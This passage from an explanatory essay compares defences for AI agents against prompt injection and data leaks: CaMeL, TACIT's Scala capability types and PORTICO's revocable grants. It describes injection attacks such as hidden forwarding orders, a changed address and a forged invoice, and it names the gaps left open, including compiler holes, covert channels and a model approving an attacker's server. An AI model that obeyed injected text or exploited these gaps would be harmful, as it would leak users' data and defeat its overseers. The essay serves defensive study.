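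If the e-mail contains a hidden order to forward all of Alice's mail to an attacker, the order has no effect on the program, because the privileged model has already written it, with no line that forwards mail.

The attacker can still try to influence a value. The hidden text could say that Bob has a new address, and the quarantined model might return that address. Willison's original design would then have sent the reminder there. The CaMeL paper identified this flaw and proposed the labels as a solution.

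CaMeL also solves the problem with the forged invoice. A request to summarise the morning's mail produces a program that never touches the supplier list. If Alice does ask for an update from the invoice, the new account number is labelled as coming from an e-mail, and the policy can require her approval. Tymshare's compiler kept no record of whose authority it was using, and CaMeL's labels provide a similar record for data. The labels are not capabilities in Hardy's sense, since holding a labelled value doesn't by itself give a program the right to do anything.

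CaMeL's designers tested it on AgentDojo, a set of assistant tasks combined with prompt-injection attacks. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Almost every attack failed. Odersky and colleagues reproduce results for two models in which one out of 1,926 attacks succeeded.

The lost tasks are partly due to the design. The privileged model has to plan before it has read anything, which works badly for a request such as "do what Bob asks in his e-mail". CaMeL also can't keep a false statement in an e-mail out of a summary, because Alice asked to be told what the e-mail says.

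### Checking the agent's program with a compiler

Martin Odersky, who designed the programming language Scala, and his colleagues also have the agent write a program, but a compiler checks it before it runs. Their system, TACIT, uses an experimental feature of Scala 3 that records in a function's type which capabilities the function can use.

For example, a function that counts the words in a text and does nothing else has the type

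String → Int.

If it also writes to a file f, its type becomes

String →{f} Int.

TACIT puts secret data in a wrapper called Classified, which accepts only functions whose types list no capabilities. An agent can therefore count the words in a secret contract, but the compiler rejects any program that tries to write the contract to a file or send it over the network. The result of each computation is also wrapped, so an agent that prints it gets only asterisks, while the user sees the real text. A separate, trusted model can summarise the contract, and the summary stays wrapped too.

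This prevents the leak that the sandbox allowed. Alice's agent could still work with the password file, but it could not send the file's contents to the cloud.

In the main security test, two models worked on a project with a folder of secrets. The team paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with each of 10 injected attacks and added 11 prompts in which the user tried to get the secrets, sometimes by posing as an administrator. With the wrapper, neither model leaked anything in 131 trials. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked in 2 trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11.

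Most of those leaks came from the 11 malicious prompts. The injected attacks succeeded in none of Claude's 120 trials and 3 of MiniMax's, so this experiment says more about dishonest users than about hostile documents. AgentDojo tests injection more thoroughly:

| Model | Tasks in | CaMeL completed | TACIT completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Banking | 52.8% | 56.9% |
| | Office work | 53.8% | 50.5% |
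| | Slack messaging | 48.6% | 40.0% |
| | Travel | 1.4% | 64.3% |
| o4-mini-high | Banking | 62.5% | 59.0% |
| | Office work | 81.4% | 52.9% |
| | Slack messaging | 68.6% | 47.6% |
| | Travel | 74.3% | 68.6% |

TACIT, like CaMeL, let through one attack in 1,926. Even that one is doubtful, because the agent booked the right hotel and only quoted a review that recommended another. Odersky and colleagues call the two systems' completion rates comparable, but o4-mini-high's rates on office and Slack tasks differ more than that suggests. The table has no figures for an undefended agent, so it doesn't show how much either system's protection lowers completion rates.

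Other tests do compare TACIT with ordinary tool calls. In simulated customer service, three models solved between 0.8 and 3.7 percentage points more tasks when they wrote Scala. The team attributes this to clearer data formats and helpful compiler error messages. In repairing real software, MiniMax solved 41.7% of the problems with TACIT and 43.3% with ordinary tool calls.

TACIT depends on type safety as heavily as the applet sandbox did, and one hole in the compiler could expose everything. It forbids agents to use unchecked type conversions and reflection, the feature that attackers exploited in Java in 2012. The core of its type system has machine-checked proofs, whereas Java's had no formal description in 1996, but the proofs do not yet cover all of the restricted language that agents use. Programmers can also mark a library as safe on their own responsibility, and a mistake would be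 as dangerous as a careless privileged block in Java. TACIT does not close covert channels such as timing, and its guarantees do not cover ordinary commands that an agent starts outside Scala.

### Access that ends with the step

An agent that needs a file for five minutes may keep access to it all day. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes PORTICO, a reference monitor that withdraws access when the step that needed it ends. Before the agent starts, somebody writes a contract for the task. It lists what the agent may use from the beginning, what it may request later, what ends each grant, and what it may never do.

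In the paper's main example, an agent has to add a time limit to one part of a program and carry the change over to a second file:

1. The agent starts with access to the first file, its test and the command that runs the test.
2. It tries to read some packaging notes. The contract doesn't allow this, so PORTICO refuses.
3. It requests the second file. The contract allows this request, and PORTICO issues handles, which are references that work only for this file and this grant.
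4. The agent uses the handles to read and edit the file.
5. PORTICO runs the tests. When they pass, it cancels the handles.
6. If the agent tries an old handle again, PORTICO refuses.

The agent may remember the file's name, but the name gives it no access. The agent also can't extend or end a grant by claiming that a step is or isn't finished, because PORTICO relies on events it can detect itself. Cancelling a handle has the same effect as revoking access through the intermediary that Redell described in 1974.

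Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that issued the same grants at the same moments but never withdrew them. After the step had ended, PORTICO refused all ten attempts to reuse access, and the other version allowed all ten. PORTICO also blocked a script from writing to a file with an old handle in all six further cases, and the other version allowed the writes. These results confirm that revocation works as designed, but they do not show how often an agent with leftover access would do harm.

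PORTICO's drawbacks are clearer. On 37 coding tasks, each run five times, agents finished 161 of 185 runs under PORTICO, compared with 180 under a fixed list of permissions. When they could not request more access, they finished only about a fifth. In tests on real software projects, agents completed 31 of 42 runs under PORTICO and all 42 under the version without revocation. Some contracts had ended a grant too early or offered no way to renew it.

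PORTICO recorded no forbidden actions in any of its main tests. This is limited evidence that it works, because it blocked actions based on the same contract that the researcher used to decide which actions counted as forbidden.

A second paper, *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), describes a system that checks each part of an action separately. For example, it lets an error log determine which file the agent opens, but not whether somebody has approved a change. In 400 coding episodes, the system let no unauthorised action through and the agent safely completed 231 tasks. The other 169 included ordinary failures by the agent as well as refusals.

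### Who writes the policy?

Few developers ever wrote detailed policies for Java, and the new designs all need a policy too. CaMeL needs rules about trusted recipients, TACIT needs to be told which folders are secret, and PORTICO needs a contract for each task. An administrator could write Birch's Java policy once and keep it until the program changed, but an agent may do twenty different tasks in a day.

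In a passage that Willison quotes, the CaMeL paper acknowledges that users have to specify and maintain security policies, and that frequent requests for approval can wear them down. Willison adds that after two decades in application security he still has trouble working out such policies.

Large companies can assign the job to specialists. OpenAI describes a network policy for its own use of Codex that allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Tran and colleagues propose a central system, out of the agents' reach, that would issue narrow permissions specifying the destination, the type of data and the purpose. Fixed rules would decide the clear cases, and a model would judge those that depend on context. They have not tested this design, and the model's decisions would lack the guarantee that a fixed rule gives.

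Alice has no security department. If Claude Code's users are typical, she will probably grant too much. By June 2026, 49.5% of its active command-line users had a rule that approved some shell commands in advance. Anthropic counts 5% who allowed every command, and another 43% whose rules allowed a general tool such as Python, which can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Rules this broad are equivalent to Java's AllPermission, and people adopted them for much the same reason. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because every new capability needs configuring.

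Anthropic's auto mode ignores permission rules broad enough to let an agent run any code, so its classifier still reviews those commands. Java had no comparable defence when a policy granted code AllPermission.

The designers of the capability systems answer that most of the work is reusable. TACIT's common library has about 1,000 lines, and each new set of tools needs a few hundred more. An agent can help write those lines, and a person then reviews them. Santos-Grueiro reports that eight templates reproduced 35 of 36 contract structures set aside for testing. He did not measure how long people take to write or review a contract, the burden that mattered most for Java.

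Models can also write the policy while they work, and Claude Code already does this for network access. In auto mode with the sandbox on, the model lists the hosts that each command needs, and the classifier reviews the list along with the command. If the classifier approves, only that command can reach those hosts, and only while it runs. Alice doesn't have to write a policy, and no permission remains for a later command to misuse. Java's programmers never had a tool that could propose such narrow permissions each time.

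A model that has just read a hostile web page may list the attacker's server as necessary. The classifier must then notice, but two models can make the same mistake. PORTICO avoids this problem by not letting the agent write its own contract, and CaMeL's planner avoids it by reading only the user's request. But a request such as "sort out my invoices" doesn't specify which changes to the supplier list are legitimate, so a policy based on it alone would be either too strict or too permissive.

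A bad policy can also do harm even when a system enforces it perfectly. When Santos-Grueiro tested faulty contracts, a contract that was too narrow blocked legitimate work, and PORTICO enforced another that granted the wrong access. If a model writes the contracts, somebody still has to notice such errors, and people who approve 97% of prompts may approve contracts just as readily.

Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans submitted for their approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may have been objecting to the proposed programming more than to any danger. Still, Alice is more likely to notice "change Birch's bank account" in a three-line plan than in her fiftieth permission request.
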